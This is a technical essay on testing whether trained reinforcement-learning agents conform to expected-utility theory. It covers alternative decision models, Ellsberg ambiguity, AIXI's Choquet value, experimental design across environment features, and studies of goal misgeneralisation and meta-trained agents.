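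The weighting functions violate independence in the same way as in rank-dependent utility. The reference point changes what counts as an outcome, so it needs a different test. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to compare two gambles. The first gave an even chance of losing 20 or winning 50. The second gave an even chance of losing 50 or winning a prize, and people stated the prize that would make the two gambles equally good. The median answer was 112. Tversky and Kahneman then added 70 to the three fixed payoffs, so that neither gamble could lose money. If only the differences between payoffs mattered, the answer would have risen to 182, but it was 149. Avoiding a loss was evidently worth more to people than avoiding an equal reduction in a gain.

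For a trained agent, 70 could be a large share of its total resources, so its utility function alone might explain a similar shift. To rule this out, a tester can keep the final totals the same across two versions of the choice. In one, the agent receives 70 and then chooses between gambles with losses. In the other, it starts with nothing and chooses between the same gambles with 70 added to every payoff. An agent that maximises expected utility over final totals must choose the same way in both.

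The reference point can be a value other than zero, such as the agent's average reward in training. A researcher who chooses it after seeing the results adds another free parameter.

### Weighted utility

In weighted utility, each outcome has a positive weight g(x) as well as a utility:

WU(L) = [p₁g(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁g(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)].

Dividing by the total weight makes this an average again, which equals expected utility when all the weights are equal. Suppose utility is linear, winning nothing has weight 2, and every other outcome has weight 1. The agent then values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 3,200/1.2 ≈ 2,667, so it prefers a sure 3,000. But it prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, which it values at 800/1.8 ≈ 444, to a 25% chance of 3,000, which it values at 750/1.75 ≈ 429. The agent therefore shows the common-ratio effect without distorting probabilities.

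Weighted utility gives up independence but keeps betweenness. Mixing two lotteries mixes the numerator and denominator of the weighted-utility formula in the same proportions, so the value of the mixture lies between the values of the two lotteries. Chew and Epstein (1989) identify a family of models that retain betweenness, including those in earlier work by Chew and MacCrimmon. In the probability triangle, weighted utility's indifference curves are still straight lines but are no longer parallel, while those of rank-dependent utility are generally curved. A tester who finds a common-ratio effect can therefore offer the agent a coin flip between two lotteries that it values equally. If the agent is indifferent between the flip and either lottery, weighted utility is a better candidate than rank-dependent utility.

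Philosophers also disagree about which model is more rational. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) regard betweenness as a compelling requirement and criticise risk-weighted expected utility, a rank-dependent model, for violating it. They favour weighted utility because its risk aversion can grow with the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain that a weighted-utility agent can be almost risk-neutral with small sums and cautious with its life savings.

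### Mean-variance valuation and entropic risk

Mean-variance valuation adds a multiple of the variance to the average reward:

MV(X) = E[X] + β Var[X].

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse. A variance penalty violates monotonicity as well as independence. With β = −1, a free ticket with a 10% chance of 20 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 36. Its score is −34, so the agent refuses the ticket, although it can't lose anything by accepting. An expected-utility maximiser with an increasing utility function would accept it.

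Many other choices don't distinguish between the two models. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a box that always pays 0 and a box that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. With β = −1, the agent chooses the first box, and so does any expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function. They write that a risk-sensitive agent does not conform to expected utility, but their formula for expected utility covers only the risk-neutral case.

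The entropic risk measure is a common alternative to variance in reinforcement learning. For a total return X and a risk-aversion parameter a > 0, the corresponding valuation is

C(X) = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)].

For small a, this is approximately E[X] − (a/2)Var[X], and for larger a it also depends on other features of the distribution, such as its skewness. It looks like a departure from expected utility, because the value isn't an average. But consider an expected-utility maximiser with the exponential utility function u(x) = −e^(−ax). The expected utility of X is

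EU(X) = −E[e^(−aX)], so C(X) = −(1/a) ln(−EU(X)).

The right-hand side increases with EU(X), so the two valuations rank every pair of gambles in the same order. C(X) is the certainty equivalent of X under exponential utility, because u(C(X)) = EU(X). The same argument works for a risk-seeking agent, with negative a and the utility function e^(−ax).

An agent that uses this measure therefore can't show the common-ratio effect. With a = 0.0005, it values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,354, so it chooses a certain 3,000 instead. It values a 25% chance of 3,000 at 432 and a 20% chance of 4,000 at 380, so it chooses the 3,000 option again. If returns follow a normal distribution, C(X) is exactly E[X] − (a/2)Var[X]. Mean-variance valuation and exponential utility then give the same values, so a test that uses only normally distributed returns can't distinguish them.

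This equivalence holds for one-off gambles over total return, but it can fail for an agent that applies the measure again at every step and discounts the result. Suppose a = 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent has an even chance of receiving 0 or 10 at the next step. If the agent learns which only at that step, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 3.80 ≈ 3.42 now. If it learns immediately, the gamble is worth 3.52. The discounted return is 0 or 9 with equal chance in both cases, so no utility function over total return can explain the difference.

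### Ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

The models so far assume known probabilities. When an agent doesn't know them, expected utility requires it to act on a single set of subjective probabilities, called a prior. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no prior can explain.

Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 green balls, and another contains 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. An agent with a single prior would prefer the first urn when red wins only if it thought fewer than half the balls in the second were red. It would then think more than half were green, and so prefer the second urn when green wins. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that making the prior more pessimistic about one colour doesn't make the agent prefer the first urn in both cases, because the tester can change which colour wins.

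Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10. According to Siniscalchi, in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ellsberg ran no experiments himself, but later experiments found the pattern he described. People typically prefer betting on red to betting on green, but prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". If P is the agent's prior, the first preference requires P(red) > P(green). The second requires

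P(green) + P(blue) > P(red) + P(blue),

and therefore P(green) > P(red). This is a contradiction for every prior. Risk aversion can't resolve it, because every bet pays either 10 or nothing and the agent simply prefers the higher chance of 10.

Maxmin expected utility replaces the prior with a set C of priors and values each option by its worst case:

MEU(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all P in C.

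Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0, and let C contain every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3. The bet on red is then worth 1/3, and the bet on green is worth 0 because there may be no green balls. The bet on "green or blue" is worth 2/3 and the bet on "red or blue" 1/3. These values match the typical preferences. A less pessimistic agent could use a weighted average of each bet's worst and best cases, and would show the same preferences if it gave the best case less than half the weight.

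Choquet expected utility replaces the prior with a capacity v, which assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. Larger events get at least as much as the smaller events they contain, but the numbers needn't add up as probabilities do. If an option's outcomes are x₁ to xₙ, from worst to best, and Eᵢ is the event that it pays at least xᵢ, then

CEU(f) = u(x₁) + v(E₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + v(Eₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

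This is the rank-dependent formula with v(Eᵢ) in place of w(Pᵢ). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, red has a capacity of 1/3, "green or blue" 2/3, green 1/9 and "red or blue" 4/9. These numbers also reproduce Ellsberg's preferences.

Maxmin and Choquet expected utility both weaken the independence axiom. Maxmin keeps it only for mixtures with options whose odds don't depend on the unknown event, and Choquet keeps it when all the options rank the events in the same order. A Choquet agent that is averse to ambiguity is also a maxmin agent for some set of priors.

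A tester can detect ambiguity aversion by offering a bet on green, a bet on blue, and a bet in which a coin flip after the draw decides which of the two colours wins. The maxmin agent above values each of the first two bets at 0. It values the third at 1/3, because the chance of drawing green or blue is known to be 2/3 and the flip then gives the agent a 1/2 chance of winning. An expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer the third bet to both of the others.

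Ambiguity aversion should fade with experience. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that the priors in the set become more alike as the agent observes more draws, until the worst case is no different from the others. A tester who lets it sample for too long may therefore find no ambiguity aversion, even if the agent follows the maxmin rule.

### A Choquet value function for AIXI

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised reinforcement-learning agent that no computer can run exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones exponentially more prior probability, and maximises expected reward across all of them.

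*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to other utility functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter explore treating it as ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that fills the gap, and the Choquet formula gives a policy's expected utility under the worst of them.

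They prove that this gives exactly the standard value function when rewards are never negative, zero is a possible reward, and the sum of the discount factors is finite. In that case, the worst way to fill the gap is an endless series of zero rewards, which has the same value as dying.

Wyeth and Hutter's example of a "perilous" environment shows that, without a zero reward, "pessimism" about missing predictions can make an agent less cautious about termination. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t). Under the standard value function, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of the second policy is higher. If the worst continuation gives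 a reward of 1 at every later step, that value is 4/3, which exceeds the safe policy's value of 1.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Continuity means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without it, an agent might always gain by waiting one more step, for example if its only reward is 1 − 1/t for acting at step t. They prove that a program can approximate the Choquet value from below if it can do the same for the utility function and the agent's beliefs. A program can't always approximate the standard value function from below when rewards are negative.

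These are theorems about an ideal agent, and they don't imply that training will produce Choquet preferences. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They also show that their Choquet values are ordinary expected utilities if the outcomes include histories that end early, so whether the generalised AIXI departs from expected utility depends on what counts as an outcome.

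### Incomplete preferences and several utility functions

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no ranking between two options. We can represent such an agent with a set U of utility functions:

A ≽ B if and only if EU_u(A) ≥ EU_u(B) for every u in U.

If an agent's utility functions disagree about which of two options is better, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. This model drops completeness but keeps independence. Truman Bewley's model of ambiguity does the same with a set of priors, so an agent facing Ellsberg's urn would have no preference between red and green.

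A small improvement to one option can show that someone's preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't rank a military career against the priesthood. The person still can't rank them when the military salary is slightly higher, although they clearly prefer the higher salary to the lower one. If they had considered the two careers equally good, any raise would have made them prefer the military.

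A trained agent has to choose something, so a tester must infer its preferences from how often it chooses each option. Suppose it chooses A over B half the time, and A⁺ is A with a small bonus. Under expected utility with softmax noise, A and B have equal utility, so the agent should choose A⁺ over B as often as it chooses A⁺ over A. If it chooses A⁺ over A 95% of the time but over B only 50%, a single utility function with softmax noise doesn't fit. One explanation is that the agent's preferences are incomplete. Another is that it can compare similar options more accurately than dissimilar ones.

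The set of utility functions doesn't fully determine what the agent will choose. Suppose one function ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst and another ranks them C, B, A. One rule allows any option that is best under at least one function, which excludes B. A more permissive rule allows any option unless all the functions rank the same alternative above it, which allows all three. A researcher who fits the model has to specify the rule as well as the utilities.

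### Comparing models fairly

A generalised model always fits data at least as well as the version of expected utility it contains, because some values of its extra parameters reduce it to that version. It will usually fit slightly better even when the agent maximises expected utility with some random errors, since the extra parameters can fit the errors. With enough data, each unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood of the fitted choices by about 0.5 on average and lowers that of an equally large set of new choices by about the same amount.

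Researchers should therefore fit the models to some of an agent's choices and compare how well they predict the rest. Holding out a whole type of gamble, such as those with small probabilities or three outcomes, is a harder test than holding out choices at random. The comparison should also use the same outcomes and noise model throughout. This matters as much for prospect-theory fits to language models as for fits to small reinforcement-learning agents.

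The assumed form of the utility function can also affect which theory fits best. Tversky and Kahneman warn that assuming a particular formula, such as a power function, mixes a test of the theory with a test of the formula. If an agent has exponential utility but the researcher allows only power functions, prospect theory may fit better only because its weighting function compensates for the wrong utility function. Researchers should therefore try a flexible utility function before rejecting expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory, as Tversky and Kahneman fitted it, has five parameters, while expected utility with a power function has one.

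Researchers also need to check that their test battery can identify the parameters. Suppose every option offers a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing. An agent with linear utility that squares probabilities values this at p²x. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility values it at p√x, which is the square root of p²x. The two agents therefore rank all such options identically, and no amount of data from these gambles can separate them. The earlier coin flip, which gives the agent either a sure 25 or an even chance of 0 or 100, does separate them. The expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the flip and either of its outcomes, while the agent that squares probabilities would pay to get the sure 25 instead of the flip.

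Simulation can reveal such problems before the experiment. The researcher creates artificial agents with known parameters, gives them the planned gambles, and checks whether the fitting procedure recovers those parameters. The researcher should also simulate agents from each rival model and count how often the comparison selects the right one. If it selects rank-dependent utility for 30% of simulated expected-utility maximisers, then selecting it for one trained agent is weak evidence that the agent departs from expected utility.

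## What makes a training environment complex, and how to isolate its effect

A researcher can fit rival models to one agent's choices to learn which model describes that agent. To learn whether training in complex environments causes agents to depart from expected-utility maximisation, the researcher has to train many agents in different environments and compare them. "Complexity" is too vague to vary in an experiment, so the first step is to break it into separate features.

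### Features of a training environment

Start with a very simple environment. In each episode, the agent chooses once between a sure reward of 3 and an 80% chance of 4, and it can see the odds. Eight changes would make this environment more complex:

- *Number of tasks*: the amounts and odds differ between episodes. Training an agent with memory on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it learns to adapt within each new task, is known as meta-training.
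- *Randomness*: payoffs vary more widely around the same average.
- *Hidden state*: the agent can't see the odds and has to infer them from past outcomes.
- *Correlation over time*: the odds drift, or one win makes another more likely.
- *Compounding*: each gamble multiplies the agent's resources instead of adding to them.
- *Early termination*: the episode ends if the agent runs out of resources.
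- *Other agents*: the payoffs depend on what others do. If the others are learning too, the odds keep changing.
- *Novelty*: the agent meets situations unlike any it has met before.

*MDP Playground* (2019), a set of adjustable test environments for reinforcement learning, has a similar list. It includes randomness, irrelevant features, reward delay and sequence length, the number of consecutive actions an agent must perform to earn a reward. Delay and sequence length both make memory necessary. If a reward requires three actions in a row and arrives two steps late, the agent needs its last five observations and actions to choose optimally.

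Some features of an environment change which policy is best. Suppose an agent has 3 units of energy, each worth one unit of reward, and can take a coin flip that wins 4 units or loses 3. The flip gains 0.5 on average. But if running out of energy ends the episode and forfeits a future reward of 20, the flip also lowers expected future reward by 10, so an agent that maximises expected return refuses it.

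Other features, such as a flashing light that has nothing to do with the reward, only make the best policy harder to find. The light would make a useful control. If agents trained with it depart from expected utility as much as agents trained with hidden odds, the likely cause is the difficulty of learning.

Changing one feature of an environment can also change another. If an agent starts with 100 and wins or loses 50 on each of ten coin flips, its final total averages 100, with a standard deviation of 158. If it instead wins or loses half its current total on each flip, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 288. Comparing agents trained in these two environments would therefore not separate the effect of compounding from the effect of greater randomness. Reducing the stake in the second environment to 36.5% of the current total would make the standard deviations equal.

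### Savage's small worlds

Some authors think expected utility applies only to certain kinds of environment. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to events without agreed probabilities by deriving an agent's subjective probabilities from its preferences. He intended this theory only for what he called small worlds. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world, an agent can always look before it leaps, by working out in advance how to respond to anything that might happen, whereas in a large world it has to cross some bridges when it comes to them.

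A world can have unknown probabilities and still be small. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) places both risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where one could in principle learn them, in small worlds. Ellsberg's urns are therefore small worlds. Large worlds involve ill-defined problems, such as planning for a technology that nobody has invented yet.

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that building AI on expected utility restricts it to small worlds. He wrote that all AI systems at the time, including chatbots and search engines, were limited in this way. He expects AI agents to fit the theory better than people do within their domains, because they have fewer biases and can learn to correct their errors, but they may not behave rationally outside those domains. This suggests that novelty should cause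 more departures from the theory than randomness or hidden odds.

But Savage's restriction concerns when it is reasonable to demand consistent choices, and it doesn't predict how a trained agent will choose. An agent could violate the axioms in a casino or satisfy them in a world its designers never understood.

A complex simulator can also be a small world. Its program specifies every state and probability, so with enough computing power one could work out the best response to every situation in advance. Backgammon is a small world, but it has so many states that it is a large world for an agent that must learn by playing. Whether a world is small therefore depends partly on the agent. The chapter *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* discusses where the boundary between small and large worlds lies for a decision maker that must generalise from observations, such as an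 animal that infers where food is from where it found food before. Most trained agents must also generalise from observations.

Naudé's example of chatbots seems doubtful, because users can type anything and nobody can examine every request in advance. He also states that completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough for expected utility, but independence is needed too. A rank-dependent agent can satisfy those three axioms and still show the common-ratio effect. Naudé expects learning to correct errors, but training will remove this effect only if it lowers the agent's reward in situations that occur during training.

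The idea that novelty matters has better support. Naudé cites Kuriksha's work on reinforcement-learning agents that decide how much to save. Agents that had learned to save optimally when their wealth was low did not do so when moved to high wealth, and vice versa. Saving too much or too little is a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily violate any axiom.

Evidence from people suggests that unknown probabilities alone may have little effect on overall consistency with expected utility. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. But generalised models had more room to improve on expected utility when the probabilities were unknown, and people varied considerably. These choices involved ambiguity within a small world, so they don't show what happens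 in a large one.

### A graded experiment

To test the effect of complexity directly, a researcher could train one group of agents on the simple gamble above and each of the other groups in an environment that adds one feature to it. The researcher could also vary the degree of each feature, for example by showing the agent the exact odds, an inaccurate estimate or nothing. Every group would use the same network architecture, learning algorithm and range of rewards.

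With one level of each feature and 100 agents per environment, this requires 900 agents. Testing every combination of the eight features would require 256 environments and 25,600 agents. Combining only the features that have an effect on their own would require fewer agents, but it would miss features that matter only in combination.

The agents in each group would differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the chance events in its training. If half of all agents show the common-ratio effect whatever their environment, and each environment has five agents, there is an 11% chance that the shares showing the effect in two environments will differ by at least 60 percentage points. With 100 agents per environment, the chance of a difference of at least 20 points is about 0.6%.

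After training, every agent would face the same test battery, and the researcher would compare the rival models on held-out choices. Before the test, the agents need to learn how the battery presents gambles. Practising on ordinary gambles could teach them to be risk-neutral, which would hide the effect of their main training. They could instead practise on choices where one option is plainly better, such as between a 30% and a 60% chance of the same prize. This would teach them what the numbers mean without rewarding any particular trade-off between probability and amount.

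The amount of randomness in the agents' choices should also be the same in every group. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. If two options are each worth 1 and the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy, choosing between them with equal probability is worth 1 + 0.1 ln 2 ≈ 1.07. The agent then appears to value a mixture of the two options more than either one, which violates independence.

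*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles such bonuses with expected utility by applying the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment. On this view, an agent's own randomisation doesn't count as a lottery. So when the battery tests how an agent values a coin flip between two options, the environment should flip the coin.

The experiment could have several results:

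| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Expected utility predicts choices equally well in every group | Complexity doesn't affect conformity, at least over the range tested |
| Expected utility predicts well throughout, but the fitted utility functions differ | Training changed the agents' attitudes to risk, but they still satisfy the axioms |
| Cycles and plainly worse choices become more common with complexity | The agents choose less consistently, perhaps because they are undertrained |
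| Ordering and monotonicity hold, but independence fails more often and a generalised model predicts better | The hypothesis is right for the features that produce this change |
| Every group departs from expected utility to the same extent | The cause is probably the algorithm, the network or the battery |
| Agents from the same environment fit different models | The environment doesn't determine how an agent chooses |

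The hypothesis would gain further support if the departures grew steadily with a feature, for example if the probability weighting in a rank-dependent model became stronger as the odds became harder to infer. Grau-Moya and colleagues carried out part of this design in their urn experiments, described in the next section.

### Undertraining, unfamiliar gambles and limited networks

Even with this design, a difference between groups could have causes other than complexity. Agents usually learn more slowly in harder environments, so after the same number of training steps they will be further from the best policy and might violate the axioms for that reason alone.

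The researcher could instead train each group until it earns, say, 95% of the best possible return. This makes the agents equally competent, but those in harder environments get more practice. A departure that appears under both schemes is more convincing than one under only one. The researcher could also test the agents at intervals during training, since departures that shrink steadily would probably disappear with more training.

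The test gambles may also be more familiar to some groups than to others. An agent trained on many tasks may have seen thousands of sets of odds, so it might choose more consistently than an agent trained on a single gamble simply because it has trained on similar gambles. This could hide a real effect of complexity. To check this, the researcher can report results separately for gambles inside and outside the range of each group's training.

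A network that is large enough for a simple environment may be too small to represent good choices in a complex one. Repeating the experiment with larger networks, say four times the size, would show whether the departures from expected-utility maximisation shrink. If they do, complexity still caused them in the smaller networks, and real agents also have limited networks. But they would be due to the smaller networks' lack of capacity, and a generalised model that fits the smaller agents might not fit the larger ones.

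### Lost value in Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, varied one feature of training and measured how much value agents lost through poor choices. They define the "rational value loss" of an action a in state s as

L(a, s) = Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a),

where a° is the best available action and Q\* is the expected return from taking an action and choosing optimally afterwards. They add up the expected losses over an episode in the environment where the agent is deployed, and compare the total with the average loss per episode in training. The difference is the "rational risk gap".

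They prove that this gap is at most twice the sum of two parts. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training and deployment environments, and is no larger than

H L d₀ + H² L (M + 1) d.

H is the length of an episode, d₀ is the distance between the two distributions of starting states, and d is the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities, which determine where actions lead. The constant L limits how sharply values can differ between similar states, and M limits how quickly differences in the states visited can build up. Doubling H quadruples the second term because small differences have more time to accumulate.

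The intrinsic part comes from the learning algorithm. Its bound is higher when the agent's value functions are more flexible. One term in the bound shrinks with more training episodes, but others remain however long training lasts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap will disappear.

The experiments used a Deep Q-Network, which learns to estimate the value of each action with a neural network. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a grid beside a cliff, and falling off carries a penalty of 100. Taxi has only 500 states and Cliff Walking has 48, so Qian and colleagues could calculate the true values exactly. During training, but not testing, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.

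The gap grew with the amount of noise in training. At 10% noise, it averaged 35.3 ± 22.9 over five runs in Taxi and 206.7 ± 26.5 in Cliff Walking. Adding a penalty of strength 10⁻³ on large network weights reduced the gap to 15.1 ± 5.7 in Taxi and 150.1 ± 18.1 in Cliff Walking. The average reward also improved, from −42.8 to −16.2 in Taxi and from −96.3 to −43.2 in Cliff Walking. Weaker penalties of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ left the gap in Cliff Walking almost unchanged.

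Varying the environment's parameters during training, a method called domain randomisation, reduced the gap in both environments. More variety helped while more noise hurt, which is a reason to study features of complexity separately. But the noise results are confounded because testing was always free of noise, so adding noise to training also made training less like testing. Training and testing agents in all 25 combinations of the five noise levels would show how much of the effect comes from the noise itself.

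The experiments measured lost value, which doesn't show whether the agents satisfied the axioms of expected utility. For example, if an agent's reward is the amount won, a cautious expected-utility maximiser might take the 3,000 option in both common-ratio choices, losing 200 in expected reward on the first and 50 on the second. An agent that switches to the 4,000 option in the second choice violates independence, but its rational value loss is smaller, at 200 in total.

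### Training history and random seeds in mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a method much closer to the graded design, though without gambles. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and others trained on one goal and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent on the same 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

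The agents had never been rewarded for choosing between the objects in most of these pairs, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, assuming that the agent was more likely to choose the higher-scoring object. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly transitive, even among unfamiliar objects. But every option was a certain outcome, so the experiment could not test independence.

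Brown and Young also predicted agents' preferences from training history alone. Their model simulates how an agent comes to value each colour and shape, using 57 parameters shared by all the agents. On training sequences held out from fitting, the model's error was 0.153, compared with 0.207 for a version that used only the last stage of training and 0.368 for random guessing.

Early goals clearly had a lasting effect on agents' preferences. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The order of the stages mattered less overall, since a model that left it out scored 0.155. But when two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could change an agent's preferences considerably. Mixing the practice gambles into the main training of the graded experiment would therefore be safer than putting them all at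 the beginning or end.

Each agent in this study had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages across agents, but a single agent's preference could still be due to its particular seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that such accidents are common. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed, and tested each in 1,000 mazes with two new objects. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents preferred the gem, as if they cared more about colour than shape. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained good at navigating.

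Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this mainly to how computers encode colour. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Both methods earn the same reward in training, and the random seed determines which one the agent learns.

Something similar could happen with gambles. If the option with the better chance of winning always has the higher average reward in training, some agents may learn to pick the likelier win and others the higher average. Both groups would perform equally well in training, but they would choose differently between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 in the test battery.

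Some seeds also produce unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, a group of 100 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train so many agents because they simplified the maze, which cut training from about 40 hours of processor time per agent to about 40 minutes. At that speed, the 900 agents in the graded design would take about 600 hours of processor time.

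Another of the 512 agents appeared to violate transitivity, choosing cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan. Its preferences were all close to 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the cycle was almost certainly due to chance. If an agent is indifferent between three objects, the majority choices in its three pairs will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

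## Agents trained on small gambles and gridworlds

Agents trained on small, simple gambles come close to maximising expected reward, as the theory predicts. But agents trained under other schemes depart from expected utility in environments that are just as small. An experiment comparing simple and complex environments therefore has to keep the reward scheme and the agent's memory the same, since either can cause a departure by itself.

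### Why meta-training should produce risk-neutral agents

In meta-training, the agent gets a new task from the training distribution in each episode without being told which one. Suppose the tasks are slot machines that each pay 1 with some fixed probability, and all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common. Among the machines that pay out on three of their first four plays, the fifth play pays out two-thirds of the time. An agent with one play left therefore earns the most on average by valuing that play at 2/3, so it should take a sure 0.7 instead, but not a sure 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the same value if the prior is the training distribution.

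Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and no policy can earn more on average than one that acts on these updated probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to know Bayes' rule. The best policy also explores, trying an uncertain machine whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. Researchers call an agent that earns the maximum average reward Bayes-optimal. Such an agent is risk-neutral in reward, because only the average counts, and indifferent to ambiguity, because it treats the training distribution as its one prior.

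*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on 14 tasks whose best policy can be calculated exactly. In ten of them, a network had to predict the next observation in a sequence. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and each result is an average over ten separately trained agents. The agents behaved almost exactly like the calculated optimum, and training runs that differed early on converged to it.

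Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states with those of the optimal policy. In a bandit with win-or-lose payoffs, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how often each machine has won and lost. The researchers trained one network to translate these records into the agent's memory states and another to translate back, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs as the originals. For trained agents, the outputs differed little. The match between the states was weaker evidence of similarity, because the translation often fitted an untrained network's memory about as well.

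The behavioural comparison for the bandits used only total reward, since several policies can be equally good. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal options barely lowers total reward, and violations of independence tend to appear in such choices. For example, an agent that takes a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 gives up only 6% of the expected reward. If it faced such a choice in one episode in ten, it would still score more than 99% of the maximum. The bandit results therefore support approximate reward maximisation, but they can't establish that the agents satisfy the independence axiom.

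### Two urns of ten marbles

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested meta-trained agents on choices much closer to economists' gambles. The agent chose between two urns of ten marbles, and the environment drew one marble from the chosen urn. A green marble gave a reward of 1, a white one 0 and a red one −1. In training, the left urn held marbles of a single colour and the right urn held a random mixture. In the test, the left urn held only white marbles, so the agent chose between a certain reward of 0 and a lottery over −1, 0 and 1.

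The test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten marbles in three colours. In one version, the agent saw a list of the marbles in each urn and chose once. Because a neural network may respond to the order of the list, the experimenters averaged over 100 orderings for each mixture. They also trained five agents with different random seeds, which makes 33,000 choices for each training condition. In the other version, the agent saw only the marbles it drew and made 20 choices in a row from the same two urns.

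A risk-neutral agent accepts the mixed urn when it holds more green marbles than red. It accepts 30 of the 66 mixtures, rejects 30 and is indifferent to the other six. After ordinary meta-training, the agents that saw the urns' contents came close to matching this pattern.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest two possible causes and leave them for others to study. One is that the agents learned from random samples of experience, so their estimates were never exact. The other is overestimation, a known problem with algorithms that learn from the highest of several estimated values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by 1, up or down with equal chance. The higher estimate then averages 0.5 instead of 0.

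Either cause could produce a mild attitude to risk that expected utility can describe, or a violation of independence. The 66 mixtures allow a common-ratio test that can distinguish these two outcomes. White marbles pay the same as the alternative, so an expected-utility maximiser's decision depends only on the ratio of green to red. It must treat an urn with two green, one red and seven white marbles the same as one with six green, three red and one white. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not analyse their results this way. Their plots also average the five agents, so a 50% choice rate could mean that each agent's choices varied or that different agents chose differently.

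When the agents had to learn the odds by sampling, the ordinarily trained agents always drew from the left urn first. This is sensible because all its marbles have the same colour, so one draw reveals what the urn is worth. Their choices settled after about eight draws.

### Outcomes that depend on the agent's valuations

Grau-Moya and colleagues designed the urn experiments mainly to produce agents that are not risk-neutral. To do this, they changed the training environment and kept the agent's learning algorithm the same. When the agent chose an urn, the environment drew ten candidate marbles and selected one with probability proportional to e^(βV), where V was the agent's current estimate of that marble's value. A negative β made marbles with low estimated values more likely to be selected, a positive β favoured those with high estimated values, and β = 0 made the draw fair.

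Agents trained with β = −1 chose the sure urn most of the time in the fair test, and agents trained with higher values of β took more risks. The same pattern held when the agents had to sample. An earlier scheme, in which the environment kept the best or worst of N draws, was too strong even with N = 2.

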